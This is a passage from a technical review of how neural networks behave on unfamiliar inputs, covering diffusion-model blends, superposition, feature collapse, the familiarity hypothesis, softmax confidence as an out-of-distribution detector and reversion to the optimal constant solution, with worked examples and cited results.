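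1 / (1 + exp(−2x/s²)),

which is the two-weight classifier with w₁ = 2/s². The best estimate of the original value is this probability minus the probability of −1. At s = 0.1, w₁ would have to be 200, so the correct estimate jumps almost at once from −1 to 1 as x passes zero. At x = 0.05 it is 0.9999. A network that had learned a gentler curve, with w₁ = 20, would estimate 0.46 there, between the two training values.

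Aithal and colleagues observed this kind of smoothing in their trained model. The network had learned to approximate the score, which is the gradient of the log probability and gives the direction of each step. The true score has sharp jumps between clusters, but the learned one was smoother, especially in the last steps. When they generated samples with the true score instead, no blends appeared, which is strong evidence that smoothing caused them. Classifiers have the opposite problem, because they switch abruptly and so leave few inputs with low confidence.

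Their evidence from images is less direct. They trained a model on pictures with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape had a one-half chance of appearing and never appeared twice in a picture. About 5% of the pictures the model generated, however, contained two copies of a shape. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's internal activations, pictures with two squares lay between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. The researchers took this as confirmation of interpolation in the network's internal space, but the plot is weak evidence of that because they made it with t-SNE. Balestriero and colleagues had tested t-SNE and seven other plotting methods on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. No corner lies inside the hull of the others, yet some appeared to in the plots from all eight methods.

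They also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands, and it generated some hands with missing or extra fingers. To detect faulty samples, they measured how much the model's estimate of the final image varied during part of the generation process. With a suitable threshold, this removed about 95% of the faulty samples in the artificial datasets and kept at least 95% of the good ones. For hands, it removed 80% of the faulty samples and kept 81% of the good ones. The researchers take this as a sign that extra fingers are also blends, although unstable estimates could have other causes.

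### Symbols generated independently

*Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation for a related failure, in which image generators draw clear letters but arrange them into nonsense. It proposes that the network generates each region of an image mostly from the noise in that region, so the symbols don't depend on one another as they should.

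They measured this with a local dependency ratio. To compute it, they took the squared gradients of a region's output with respect to every part of the input and calculated the share from the same region. A ratio of 1 means the rest of the image has no effect on that region's output.

In one experiment, every training image showed a row of 8 or 16 parentheses, with an even number of each kind. With 16, the model soon drew clear parentheses, but only about half of its rows had even counts, as expected if it chose each symbol independently. With 8, it eventually memorised much of the training data, but 25% of its images still had odd counts.

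Each image in another dataset showed four handwritten digits in a square, with the top two adding up to the same total as the bottom two. The researchers kept 200 of the 670 valid combinations out of the training data. The rule held in 20.6% of the images from a U-Net, a convolutional network with added attention, and the network's local dependency ratio stayed above 0.75. For a diffusion transformer, the rule held in about 90% of images, and the ratio fell as accuracy rose. But fewer than 0.5% of either model's images showed a valid combination that was absent from the training data, so the transformer had memorised combinations instead of learning to add.

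Both networks' architectures let them use information from the whole image, but Lu and colleagues prove that training can make a two-layer network work locally. Suppose that each symbol is 1 or −1 with equal probability and that every pair of symbols is independent, as under the parenthesis rule. If the network's output for one symbol depends only on that symbol, then the gradient for the weight on any other symbol averages to zero, because the other symbol is zero on average and independent of the first. Training therefore never makes the output depend on the other symbols. Lu and colleagues also prove that when a wide enough network starts with very small weights, early training brings it close to this state, in which each output depends only on its own symbol.

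Not all of their tests meet the condition. They describe the digits in the addition task as pairwise independent, but two zeros in the top row occur in only 1 of the 670 valid combinations, whereas independence would give about 4.5. The theorem therefore applies better to the parentheses than to the digits. A further test supports the general idea. It used properly nested parentheses, whose positions are strongly correlated, and the U-Net's local dependency ratio fell as it learned the nesting rule.

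Each account explains a failure that the other can't. Local generation can't explain the numbers between 1 and 2, because each of those samples has only one coordinate, so there is no other region to ignore. Interpolation in input space can't explain the rows of parentheses that break the rule. A row of 16 symbols is a corner of a 16-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of the others, so an invalid row lies outside the convex hull of the valid ones. Either account could explain duplicated squares and extra fingers. A model might blend two positions of a square, or it might draw a square in each position because neither region affects the other.

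Larger generators show some of the same locality. Lu and colleagues estimated the ratio for FLUX1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 while each model generated an image of a blackboard covered with formulas. For FLUX1, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.93. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, it started at 0.97 and fell to 0.45 near the end, a drop the researchers could not explain.

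## Which features training makes room for

A classifier's output layer can respond only to the features that the earlier layers pass on. The two-weight network reduces each point to one number, 5x₁ + 0.1x₂. The point (1, 5) is five units from the nearest training example, but its number is 5.5, so the network gives A a probability of 99.6%, slightly more than the 99.3% at the training point (1, 0). At (0.9, 5) the number is 5, exactly as at (1, 0), so no later layer could distinguish these two points. We can call this feature overlap, meaning that a defined and an undefined input map to the same point in feature space.

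### Features that lower no training loss

The overlap arises because the network nearly ignores x₂, which is zero in both training examples. An added hidden unit that computes max(x₂ − 1, 0) could mark (1, 5) as unfamiliar, since it would be positive there and zero at both training points. But because it is off at both training points, none of its weights would get a gradient, just as w₂ gets none.

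The same goes for a shoelace detector in a network trained only on digits. Other features, such as the thickness of the pen stroke, vary among the images but do little to distinguish one digit from another. In *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, Garrepalli (2022) points out that identifying one of k classes takes only about log₂ k bits, or 3.3 bits for ten digits, and expects a classifier to discard the rest of the information.

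A trained network can keep information that its training task doesn't require. Random starting weights pass on some information about any input, and edge detectors learned from digits also respond to the edges of a shoe. Garrepalli found that classifiers' features still held considerable information about classes absent from training. Networks whose features we know in advance help show what decides whether a feature survives training.

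### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero when it is absent and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m numbers,

h = Wx,

and the network tries to recover x with

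ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column i of W, W_i, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Before the network adds the constant b_i and applies the ReLU, output i is the sum of (W_i · W_j)x_j over all features j. If the directions are perpendicular, each output depends only on its own feature, but m dimensions have room for only m perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than m features by letting their directions overlap. The training loss weights each output's squared error by the importance assigned to its feature.

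With two features and one dimension, we can calculate when superposition lowers the loss. Let each feature be present with probability p, and let the first have importance 1 and the second importance I. The model can store only the first feature and always output the second's average value, which gives a loss of I times the second feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4).

The alternative is to store the features in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The ReLU then restores either feature perfectly when it appears alone. When both appear, each output falls short by the smaller of the two values, which gives an average loss of p²(1 + I)/6. Storing both is better when

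I > 2p / (4 − 5p).

If each feature appears in 5% of inputs, the second feature needs only 2.7% of the first one's importance to be worth storing. If each appears in half of the inputs, it needs 67%, and if both are always present, storing both is never better than storing one. A feature with no importance is not worth storing, however rarely it appears. Superposition fails when both features are at full strength, because h is then 0, the same as for an empty input, and the network restores neither.

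Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. A feature got its own dimension, shared one, or got none, depending on its importance and frequency, and the transitions between these outcomes were abrupt. Given five features of differing importance, a network with two dimensions stored only the two most important when the features were present in most inputs, but stored more when they were rare. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions never lowers the loss.

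### How much of a dimension each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure a feature's share of the dimensions by its capacity,

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)².

A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. Two equally long features in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and an ignored feature has 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

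When the loss is at its minimum, a little more capacity would reduce it by the same amount whichever partly stored feature received it. If one feature would benefit more than another, moving some capacity to it would lower the loss further. A feature gets a full dimension if, once it has that dimension, extra capacity would still reduce the loss by more than this shared amount. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less.

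Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that has to compute the sum of v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. If two features' directions overlap, the network's output also contains their product x_i x_j, which the correct answer doesn't. The average loss is

(k − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)².

The part multiplied by k − 1 measures how badly the network captures each feature's true effect. The part multiplied by 2 penalises what the paper calls "hallucinated correlations", meaning effects that the network assigns to pairs of features but that are absent from the data. Here k is the average fourth power of a feature's value, which grows as features become rarer. When features are rare, accurate individual effects therefore matter much more than false pair effects, so the best weights store more features even though this produces some false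 effects.

Their formulas give thresholds for when a feature is worth storing. The table applies them to six features in three dimensions, where five features have an importance of 1 and the importance of the sixth varies.

| Chance that a feature is present | k | Sixth feature gets nothing below | Sixth feature gets a full dimension above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 18 | 0.18 | 2.1 |
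| 1% | 180 | 0.018 | 2.5 |

The calculation gives every feature the same variance, so rarer features have larger values when they appear. This helps explain why the lower threshold falls so far.

A feature with zero importance gets no capacity at any k, even if the network has unused dimensions. Widening the network would therefore not necessarily make it store a feature that marks inputs as undefined. To be stored, that feature has to affect the training loss, and Outlier Exposure can make it do so.

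### Five features in a pentagon

When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent five equally important features in two dimensions, with each feature present in 5% of inputs, the features' directions formed a regular pentagon. Each feature has a capacity of 2/5. If the directions have length 1, we can calculate each output before the constant and the ReLU from cosines alone. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, which gives −0.81.

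| Features present | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31 | 1.31 | −0.50 | −1.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When feature 1 appears alone, the ReLU removes the negative outputs, and adding a constant of −0.31 removes the false readings of its two neighbours. The constant also lowers output 1, but longer directions can compensate. With a length of 1.20 and a constant of −0.45, the network restores any single feature of strength 1 exactly.

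Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. When both are present, the reading for feature 2, which is absent, is larger than the reading for either of them. With the longer directions and the constant of −0.45, outputs 1 and 3 are zero and output 2 is 0.45, so the output omits both features in the input and includes one that isn't there. A better output layer could not correct this, because h is exactly the vector that feature 2 alone would produce at a strength of 0.62.

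Training leaves the error in place because such pairs are uncommon. About 20% of inputs contain exactly one feature, while about 1% contain exactly two features that aren't neighbours. If the training data never combined features 1 and 3, the error would add nothing to the loss. The combination would still have a correct output, as the 7 in wet cement does and the shoe does not.

The pentagon illustrates a possible mechanism, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Large models probably do store features in superposition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) cites work that identified twelve million features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and suggested that the full number was probably orders of magnitude higher.

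False readings get smaller as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose 20 features with random directions of length 1 are present at full strength. In 512 dimensions, an absent feature's reading typically has a size of √(20/512), or 0.20, and about one absent feature in 1,100 would have a reading above 0.62. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical size is 0.07, and a reading of 0.62 would almost never occur. But trained directions aren't random, and related features may point in similar directions, so large false readings could be much more common than these figures suggest.

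### Storing examples instead of features

A network trained on too little data may store individual training examples. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with two hidden dimensions, on limited datasets with 10,000 features, each present in 0.1% of inputs. They scaled every example to the same length.

With few training examples, the features' directions formed no clear pattern, but the examples' hidden vectors formed a regular polygon, with one corner per example. With thousands of examples, the network stored five of the 10,000 features in a pentagon and largely left out the rest. Between these two extremes, adding training data first raised the network's loss on new inputs to a peak, then lowered it.

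Overlap is unavoidable in such a network, because it reduces 10,000 numbers to two and its output depends only on those two. Any new input with the same hidden vector as a stored example gets the same output, even if the inputs share no features. This follows from the formula, but the experiments didn't measure how often it happens.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the results and found the same progression, although the transitions came at different dataset sizes. When he varied how rare the features were, he found that networks began to store features once each had appeared roughly 10 times in the training data. Changing the weight decay did not change this threshold. The pattern was less clean in networks with more hidden dimensions. In another test, one example appeared five times among 30,000, and the network stored it in place of one of the five features.

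### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

The forum post *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* describes a small network that makes a different kind of error. The network receives a combined representation of several tokens from a large vocabulary and has to assign equal probability to each of those tokens and zero to all others. It has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens.

A Bloom filter compactly records which items belong to a set. It assigns each item a few positions in a row of switches and turns on those positions for every item in the set. To check an item, it tests whether all of that item's positions are on. Suppose token A has positions 1, 2 and 3, B has 3, 4 and 5, and C has 2, 4 and 5. If the set contains only A and B, all of C's positions are still on, so the filter wrongly reports C as present. The filter can make this error, but it can't miss an item that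 is in the set.

The trained network's weights followed a similar scheme. Each token had large positive weights to a seemingly random set of hidden units, and the weights out of those units matched this pattern. Given the combined input, each hidden unit was nearly on or off, and a token's logit depended on how many of its units were on.

When all of an absent token's units happened to be on, the network usually gave it about the same probability as the real tokens, and nothing in the output showed which token was absent. The network gave a small share of the probability to absent tokens with all but one of their units on.

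Training might favour this scheme because a modest increase in width makes false reports very rare. In an ideal Bloom filter with 100 switches, 5 positions per item and 10 items in the set, about 40% of the switches are on, and an absent item passes the test with a probability of about 0.4⁵, or 1%. Doubling both the switches and the positions per item squares this probability, to about 0.01%.

According to the post, there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters, and its account of the trained network's mechanism is incomplete. Collisions of this kind could make a larger model report a false fact alongside true ones, but that is an inference not tested in the post. The small network's collisions occurred on inputs drawn in the same way as its training data, so they aren't a response to undefined inputs. They show that a network can learn a scheme with rare, confident errors because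 such errors add little to the average loss.

### Feature collapse and distance-preserving networks

In an ordinary classifier, features can overlap even when there are enough dimensions to keep them apart. Cross-entropy rewards a network for separating the labels, which it can do while mapping very different inputs to nearly the same features. Researchers call this feature collapse. A score based on distance in feature space then fails, because an input the network was never trained for may lie right beside a familiar one.

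One remedy is to make the network preserve distances between inputs. If f is the function that computes the features, the aim is to keep

a|x − x′| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ b|x − x′|

for every pair of inputs x and x′, with constants a and b above zero. The lower limit prevents different inputs from collapsing together, and the upper limit prevents a small change from moving the features too far. In the two-weight example, we could keep both coordinates as features and score each label by exp(−d²), where d is the distance to its training point. The point (1, 5) would then get a score of about 10⁻¹¹ for A, instead of 99.6%.

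Two methods from 2020 apply this idea to deep networks. Like the distance-based networks of Padhy and colleagues, DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) scores an input by its distance from each class's point in feature space. It also adds a penalty that keeps the scores from becoming too sensitive or too insensitive to small changes in the training inputs.

SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) instead limits the weights in residual layers, which compute x + g(x), where g is the part that training learns. If g shrinks every distance to at most a fraction α of its original size, the triangle inequality gives

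|x + g(x) − x′ − g(x′)| ≥ (1 − α)|x − x′|.

With α below 1, two different inputs can't map to the same features. SNGP combines these layers with an output layer whose uncertainty grows as an input's features get farther from those of the training data.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth because the factors multiply. With α = 0.5, each of ten layers preserves at least half of the distance between two inputs, but together they guarantee only about a thousandth of it. Layers that reduce the number of dimensions can't preserve all distances, since any continuous function from more dimensions to fewer maps some different inputs to the same point. DUQ's penalty applies only at training inputs, so it doesn't directly constrain the features the network computes for a shoe.

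Preserving distances between inputs may also preserve differences that don't affect the label. Moving a digit a few pixels to the left changes many pixel values but not its label, while a small extra stroke can turn a familiar letter into one from another alphabet. A useful feature space would reduce the change caused by moving the digit and keep the change caused by the stroke, but distance between pixel values doesn't reliably distinguish the two.

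### Detecting the absence of familiar features

A network with no detectors for what is new about an input could still flag it as unfamiliar because the usual features are missing. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that classifiers mainly detect new categories this way. An object from a new class tends to activate fewer of the features that have large positive weights in the logits, so its highest logit tends to be lower.

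In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those six classes had about 10 active features (activations above a threshold of 1), while images of the other four classes had about 6.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features described the object or its background. The researchers trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and blurred the object in each test image to see which features depended on it. They then examined 857 images of seven new kinds of object. In the image with the lowest top logit, features that normally respond to the known object and have positive weights lowered that logit by 6.2. The three other groups of features that depended on the object lowered it by a total of 1.3.

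Across all 857 images, the positively weighted features accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score. For the new objects that registered as most familiar in the network, these features were more active than their average for the known class. This is an example of feature overlap. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for the confident mistakes that can follow when a new category closely resembles a known one.

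The hypothesis predicts that the top logit, which weights the features relevant to one class, should detect new classes better than a distance that counts all features. The distance used here, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an input is from the nearest class average, adjusting for how much the features normally vary. The table gives the AUROC for both scores and for softmax confidence.

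| Images | Known and new classes | Top logit | Softmax confidence | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 and 4 | 88.3% | 87.8% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 and 10 | 75.7% | 72.6% | 54.0% |
| ImageNette | 6 and 4 | 81.4% | 78.4% | 45.4% |
| ImageNet, easier new classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 81.8% | 78.5% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet, harder new classes | 1,000 and 1,000 | 73.2% | 71.8% | 51.5% |

The distance score did far worse, as predicted, but feature collapse could produce the same result by moving new objects close to the known classes. On the rock photographs in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, however, a different distance score clearly beat scores computed from the logits.

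Two further predictions are more specific to the familiarity explanation. Hiding a known object should make it look new. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling them from new ones fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. Training on more classes should also make new objects easier to detect, because it gives the network more varied features. On CIFAR-100, they added 80 classes to the ten known ones during training and ignored the extra labels when scoring. The AUROC for telling the known classes from ten others rose from 75.7% to 88.6%. Some features became more specialised, and new objects still activated fewer features than known ones.

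A familiarity score can miss a new object that appears beside a known one, because the known object activates all the usual features and keeps the top logit high. Dietterich and Guyer suggest detecting and scoring each object in an image separately. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes a system that computes logits for each detected animal in a photograph and combines them in several ways. If a photograph shows two known species that never appeared together in training, each animal has a high top logit, but neither species' logit is high when averaged over both animals. The system can use this difference to detect the unfamiliar combination, but it needs some example images of novelty to learn how to weigh the scores.

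Measuring new features directly requires a network that already detects them. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) starts with a network pretrained on a large dataset, whose early layers detect a wide range of patterns. It compares the activations in one of these layers with the part that the final features account for, and treats a large mismatch as novelty. The method can therefore respond to shoelaces in a photograph even if the final features ignore them, but only if detecting something like shoelaces was useful in the earlier training.

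## When networks become less confident, and which cause of failure matters most

If unfamiliar inputs activate fewer of a classifier's features, the network should often be less confident about them. This happens in the two-weight network at (0, 1), which is as far from the origin as the training points but in a direction where there are none. The logit there is 0.1, so the network gives A a probability of only 52.5%, compared with 99.3% at the training point (1, 0).

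### Confidence as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how widely this holds. They trained ordinary classifiers and used only the highest softmax probability to tell familiar inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. The table gives some of their results.

| Training data | OOD inputs | Average confidence on OOD inputs | AUROC |
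|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| MNIST | Other handwritten characters | 86% | 96% |
| MNIST | Printed characters | 92% | 85% |
| MNIST | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 62% | 95% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | 65% | 75% |
| Newspaper text | Blogs | 93% | 61% |

An average confidence of 91% on random noise is absurd as a probability of being right. Confidence still separated noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, because the network was usually even more confident about the digits. Confidence can therefore be much too high on OOD inputs and still help detect them, provided we set the threshold using the network's confidence on familiar data instead of choosing a round number such as 90%.

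The film-review classifier came close to complete uncertainty, which with two labels is a confidence of 50%. The weakest result came from a network that labels each word with its part of speech. Its high confidence on blogs isn't clearly a fault, because the same parts of speech apply there. The newsgroup result is more worrying, because posts on the five held-out subjects have no correct label among the fifteen the network learned.

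Pearce and colleagues collected results from later work and found that softmax confidence usually scored 75% to 99% at distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Methods designed to capture uncertainty typically scored only 1 to 5 points higher. A measure with no information about unfamiliarity would score 50%, so ordinary training must produce some of this information even though it isn't designed to.

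### Feature length and direction

Their explanation starts from the softmax formula written with lengths and angles. If z is the feature vector in the last hidden layer, w_i the weight vector of label i, and θ_i the angle between the two, then

p_i = exp(|w_i||z| cos θ_i) / Σ_j exp(|w_j||z| cos θ_j).

Shortening z always lowers the confidence, because it acts like raising the temperature, but turning z away from the nearest class vector can raise it. Suppose three classes have the weight vectors (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The feature vector (1, 0) points in the same direction as the third class vector, and its confidence is 66.5%. Turning it to (0.9, −0.44), which has almost the same length, lowers its cosine with the third class vector to 0.9 but raises the confidence to about 70%, mainly because the first class's logit falls by more than the third's.

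This can't happen with three classes if their vectors have equal lengths and spread out evenly. Such vectors add up to zero. Multiplying their sum by itself gives K squared lengths plus K(K − 1) products of different vectors, so the cosine between any two classes must be

−1 / (K − 1).

That is −1/2 for three classes and −1/9 for ten. Pearce and colleagues prove that, for two or three classes in this arrangement, a smaller cosine with the nearest class always lowers confidence, and they give an approximate argument for large numbers of classes. They also prove that the arrangement minimises cross-entropy loss with a penalty on the weights, assuming the classes are balanced and their average feature vectors have the same length.

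Trained networks come fairly close to this arrangement. Their added constants are small, their class vectors have similar lengths, and the cosines between those vectors are near the predicted value, though the vectors for related classes, such as dog breeds, point in somewhat similar directions. To test whether the arrangement matters, the researchers froze the class vectors of a small network in several configurations and trained the other layers on three MNIST digits. All the networks classified digits with about 99.5% accuracy, but only those with evenly spread or freely trained class vectors were good at detecting pictures of clothing.

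With evenly spread classes, a simplified formula combines length and direction:

confidence = 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−s(1/(K − 1) + cos θ))).

Here s is the length of the feature vector times the common length of the class vectors, and θ is the angle to the nearest class. The next table applies the formula to ten classes.

| s | cos θ = 1 | cos θ = 0.5 | cos θ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.99% | 98.0% | 71.4% |
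| 5 | 96.6% | 70.2% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 27.4% | 17.2% |

Halving either the length or the cosine alone has little effect on a very confident prediction, but halving both lowers its confidence to 70%. The formula assumes that every other class has a cosine of −1/(K − 1) with the feature vector, which is exact only when cos θ is 1. When cos θ is smaller, the other cosines must rise because the cosines of all K classes sum to zero, so the true confidence is lower than the table shows.

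### Networks as filters

Pearce and colleagues expect OOD inputs to produce short or badly aligned feature vectors, for a reason close to Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis. A convolutional unit responds most strongly when a patch of its input matches the pattern in its weights. A photo of a shoe contains few of the strokes that separate a 3 from an 8, and those it does contain seldom occur in the combinations found in digits. In Pearce and colleagues' networks, the feature vector's length and its highest cosine with a class vector both tended to be lower on OOD images.

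They also tested this filtering effect on a much wider range of inputs than the usual benchmarks contain. They shrank MNIST digits to 9 by 9 pixels, made every pixel black or white, and trained a convolutional network on the result. They then randomly generated about 100 million of the 2⁸¹ possible images and, for each digit, picked the five that the network labelled most confidently. These images were noisy, but all had features resembling those of real digits. The test shows which noise scores highest, but not how confident the network is about typical noise. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST network was very confident about typical noise.

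The effect seems to get stronger with depth. When Pearce and colleagues added convolutional layers to networks trained on digits or clothing, accuracy soon stopped improving, but AUROC continued to rise. This may be why plots of two-dimensional classifiers make softmax confidence look worse than it is. With only two coordinates, there is little to filter, and the easiest way to move away from the training data is to make the coordinates larger.

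### Reversion to the optimal constant solution

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) propose that the outputs of networks with high-dimensional inputs tend towards the optimal constant solution (OCS) as the inputs become less like the training data. The OCS is the output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to give every input the same output.

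For cross-entropy, the OCS is the frequency of each label in the training data, so for ten equally common digits it is 10% each. The gradient for the logit of label k is p_k − y_k, which averages to zero over the training set when p_k equals the share of examples with that label. For squared error, the OCS is the average of the training targets.

Reverting to the OCS therefore lowers confidence only if no label dominates the training data. If 90% of the training images were cats, the OCS would give "cat" a probability of 90%, and a network that reverted to it would confidently label a shoe as a cat.

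Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets with three loss functions, using convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training set. The classifier's score is 0.5 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it separates the two sets perfectly. In general, the higher this score, the closer the network's predictions came to the OCS.

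One possible explanation is that all the outputs shrink towards zero on unfamiliar inputs, which would also even out softmax probabilities. This can be tested with networks that predict a number and its standard deviation, for which the OCS has a large standard deviation because the training targets vary widely. Their predicted standard deviation rose as the inputs became less familiar, which fits the OCS hypothesis but not shrinking outputs.

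However, nearly all of these inputs, which included rotated digits, noisy photographs of cars and sketches of ImageNet objects, still had a correct label. They resemble the 7 scratched in cement more than the shoe, so the experiments provide only indirect evidence about undefined inputs. For the one text dataset, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar Amazon reviews that the network had misclassified, to make the shift larger. This selection probably favoured the hypothesis, because Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

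### How the input's influence fades

The researchers traced the reversion to two properties of trained networks. In the later layers, the weighted sums shrank as the researchers rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs, and the reduction grew from layer to layer. For example, if each of four layers passed on 70% of the normal size, 24% would remain after the fourth. The features of unfamiliar inputs also aligned less with the directions to which the next layer's weights respond most strongly, which explains why the sums shrank.

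The remaining output comes from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. Kang and colleagues isolated this contribution by setting the features at a late layer to zero and computing the output from there. The result closely matched the OCS. They found similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet, and in smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

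To explain why the constants should reproduce the OCS, the paper proves a result for two labels, 1 and −1, and a network whose only added constant is in the last layer. After long training, this constant is proportional to the sum of the labels of the smallest-margin examples. In the two-weight network, both training points have the same margin and their labels cancel, so a constant added to the logit would settle at zero and give 50%. In general, the constant approximates the OCS only if the smallest-margin examples have about the same proportions of labels as the whole training set.

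A theorem about the shrinking features covers ReLU networks with two labels, no added constants, and inputs of length at most 1. It builds on the margin results of Lyu and Li and assumes infinitely small training steps. If the network is deeper and wider than the data require, its weight matrices approach rank one. A matrix of rank one has the form σuvᵀ and turns a feature vector h into

σ(v · h)u,

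so only the number v · h reaches the next layer. An input whose features are nearly perpendicular to v loses almost all its influence at that point.

Suppose that at some layer the OOD features have, on average, a component of at most ε in the favoured direction. The theorem then limits the average size of the output to roughly

C₀(ε + C₂^(−1/L) √((L + 1)/L)),

where L is the number of layers and C₀ and C₂ are constants. As L grows, the second term in the brackets approaches 1, not zero. The training points must themselves reach an output of at least 1, so the bound alone doesn't prove that OOD outputs are smaller. The proof also assumes that training finds the smallest weights that fit the data, which Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't guarantee. Nor does it establish that OOD features miss the favoured direction. Kang and colleagues offer that as a hypothesis, and their measurements are better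 evidence for it than the theorem.

### A network that drifts towards abstaining

An ordinary classifier that reverts to the OCS still returns a label. Kang and colleagues show that with a different training objective, the same drift can lead the system to abstain. In their CIFAR-10 example, the reward is 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong label, and 0 for abstaining. The network predicts the reward for each of the ten labels and for abstaining, and the system takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

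The OCS is now the average reward for each action. A given class is correct for one image in ten, so choosing it regardless of the image earns on average

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5.

Abstaining always earns 0, so a network that reverts to the OCS will abstain. In tests on increasingly noisy photographs of cars, the predicted rewards approached the OCS and the system abstained more often. A network trained in the ordinary way instead drifts towards a probability of 10% for each class. It doesn't learn to choose "abstain", because that is never the correct label for a training image.

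On four datasets, the two systems earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor pulled ahead as the images became less familiar. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary classifier, which had no confidence threshold. A guess that is right with probability p earns p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, on average, so guessing has a positive expected reward only when p is above 80%. The researchers also tested a classifier with the best possible threshold, using OOD data to calibrate its probabilities. The reward predictor used no OOD data and trailed this classifier by only a small amount compared with its lead over the ordinary one.

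This method, too, depends on the balance of the training data. If 90% of the training images were cars, the answer "car" would score 0.5 on average. The system would then increasingly label everything a car.

### Where confidence doesn't fall

Some unfamiliar inputs strengthen the features instead of weakening them. When Kang and colleagues altered MNIST digits to raise the loss, the altered digits produced larger features than ordinary ones in every layer, and the predictions moved away from the OCS. Searching for changes that raise the loss probably aligns the features with the weights. The images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved for high scores probably avoid the weakening for the same reason.

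Inputs that nobody searched for can also do this. When Kang and colleagues blurred the faces in photographs, a network that predicted people's ages reverted to the OCS. When they added scattered bright and dark pixels instead, the network's features grew and it predicted higher ages. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Shah's apple-leaf classifier, which was usually more confident about flowers than about leaves, may be a similar case.

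More recent papers partly confirm the pattern. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) describes a CIFAR-10 classifier with two features in its last hidden layer. Images of house numbers collected near the origin of this two-dimensional feature space, even with ordinary cross-entropy training. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that OOD images tend to produce weaker and more uniform activations than familiar ones.

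But *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) argues that OOD inputs do not always have shorter feature vectors, and that the earlier evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time. In the 44 ImageNet models it examined, feature length often varied greatly among familiar images, both between and within classes. In such a model, a short feature vector may come from a familiar class.

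Short feature vectors can even make OOD inputs harder to detect. The Mahalanobis distance, which Dietterich and Guyer had compared with the top logit, tended to increase with vector length for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Plain black or single-colour images often produce small activations, so their distance was often too small to identify them as OOD. Rescaling all feature vectors to the same length before measuring the distance consistently improved detection across the models.

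How much feature length helps detection also depends on the data. The detection method in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) has a setting for how much of this length to remove. It worked best with nearly all of the length removed for CIFAR-10 and with most of it kept for ImageNet. Length and direction are therefore both useful signals, but a low value of either doesn't guarantee that an input is unfamiliar.

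### Scaling an input and changing its content

Hein and colleagues proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% along almost any ray, meaning as the input grows in length but keeps its direction. This is compatible with reversion to the OCS, which concerns changes in the input's direction, such as replacing a digit with a shoe, while its pixels stay within the same limits. Kang and colleagues' theorem covers only inputs of length at most 1, so it does not apply to the unlimited growth in Hein and colleagues' result.

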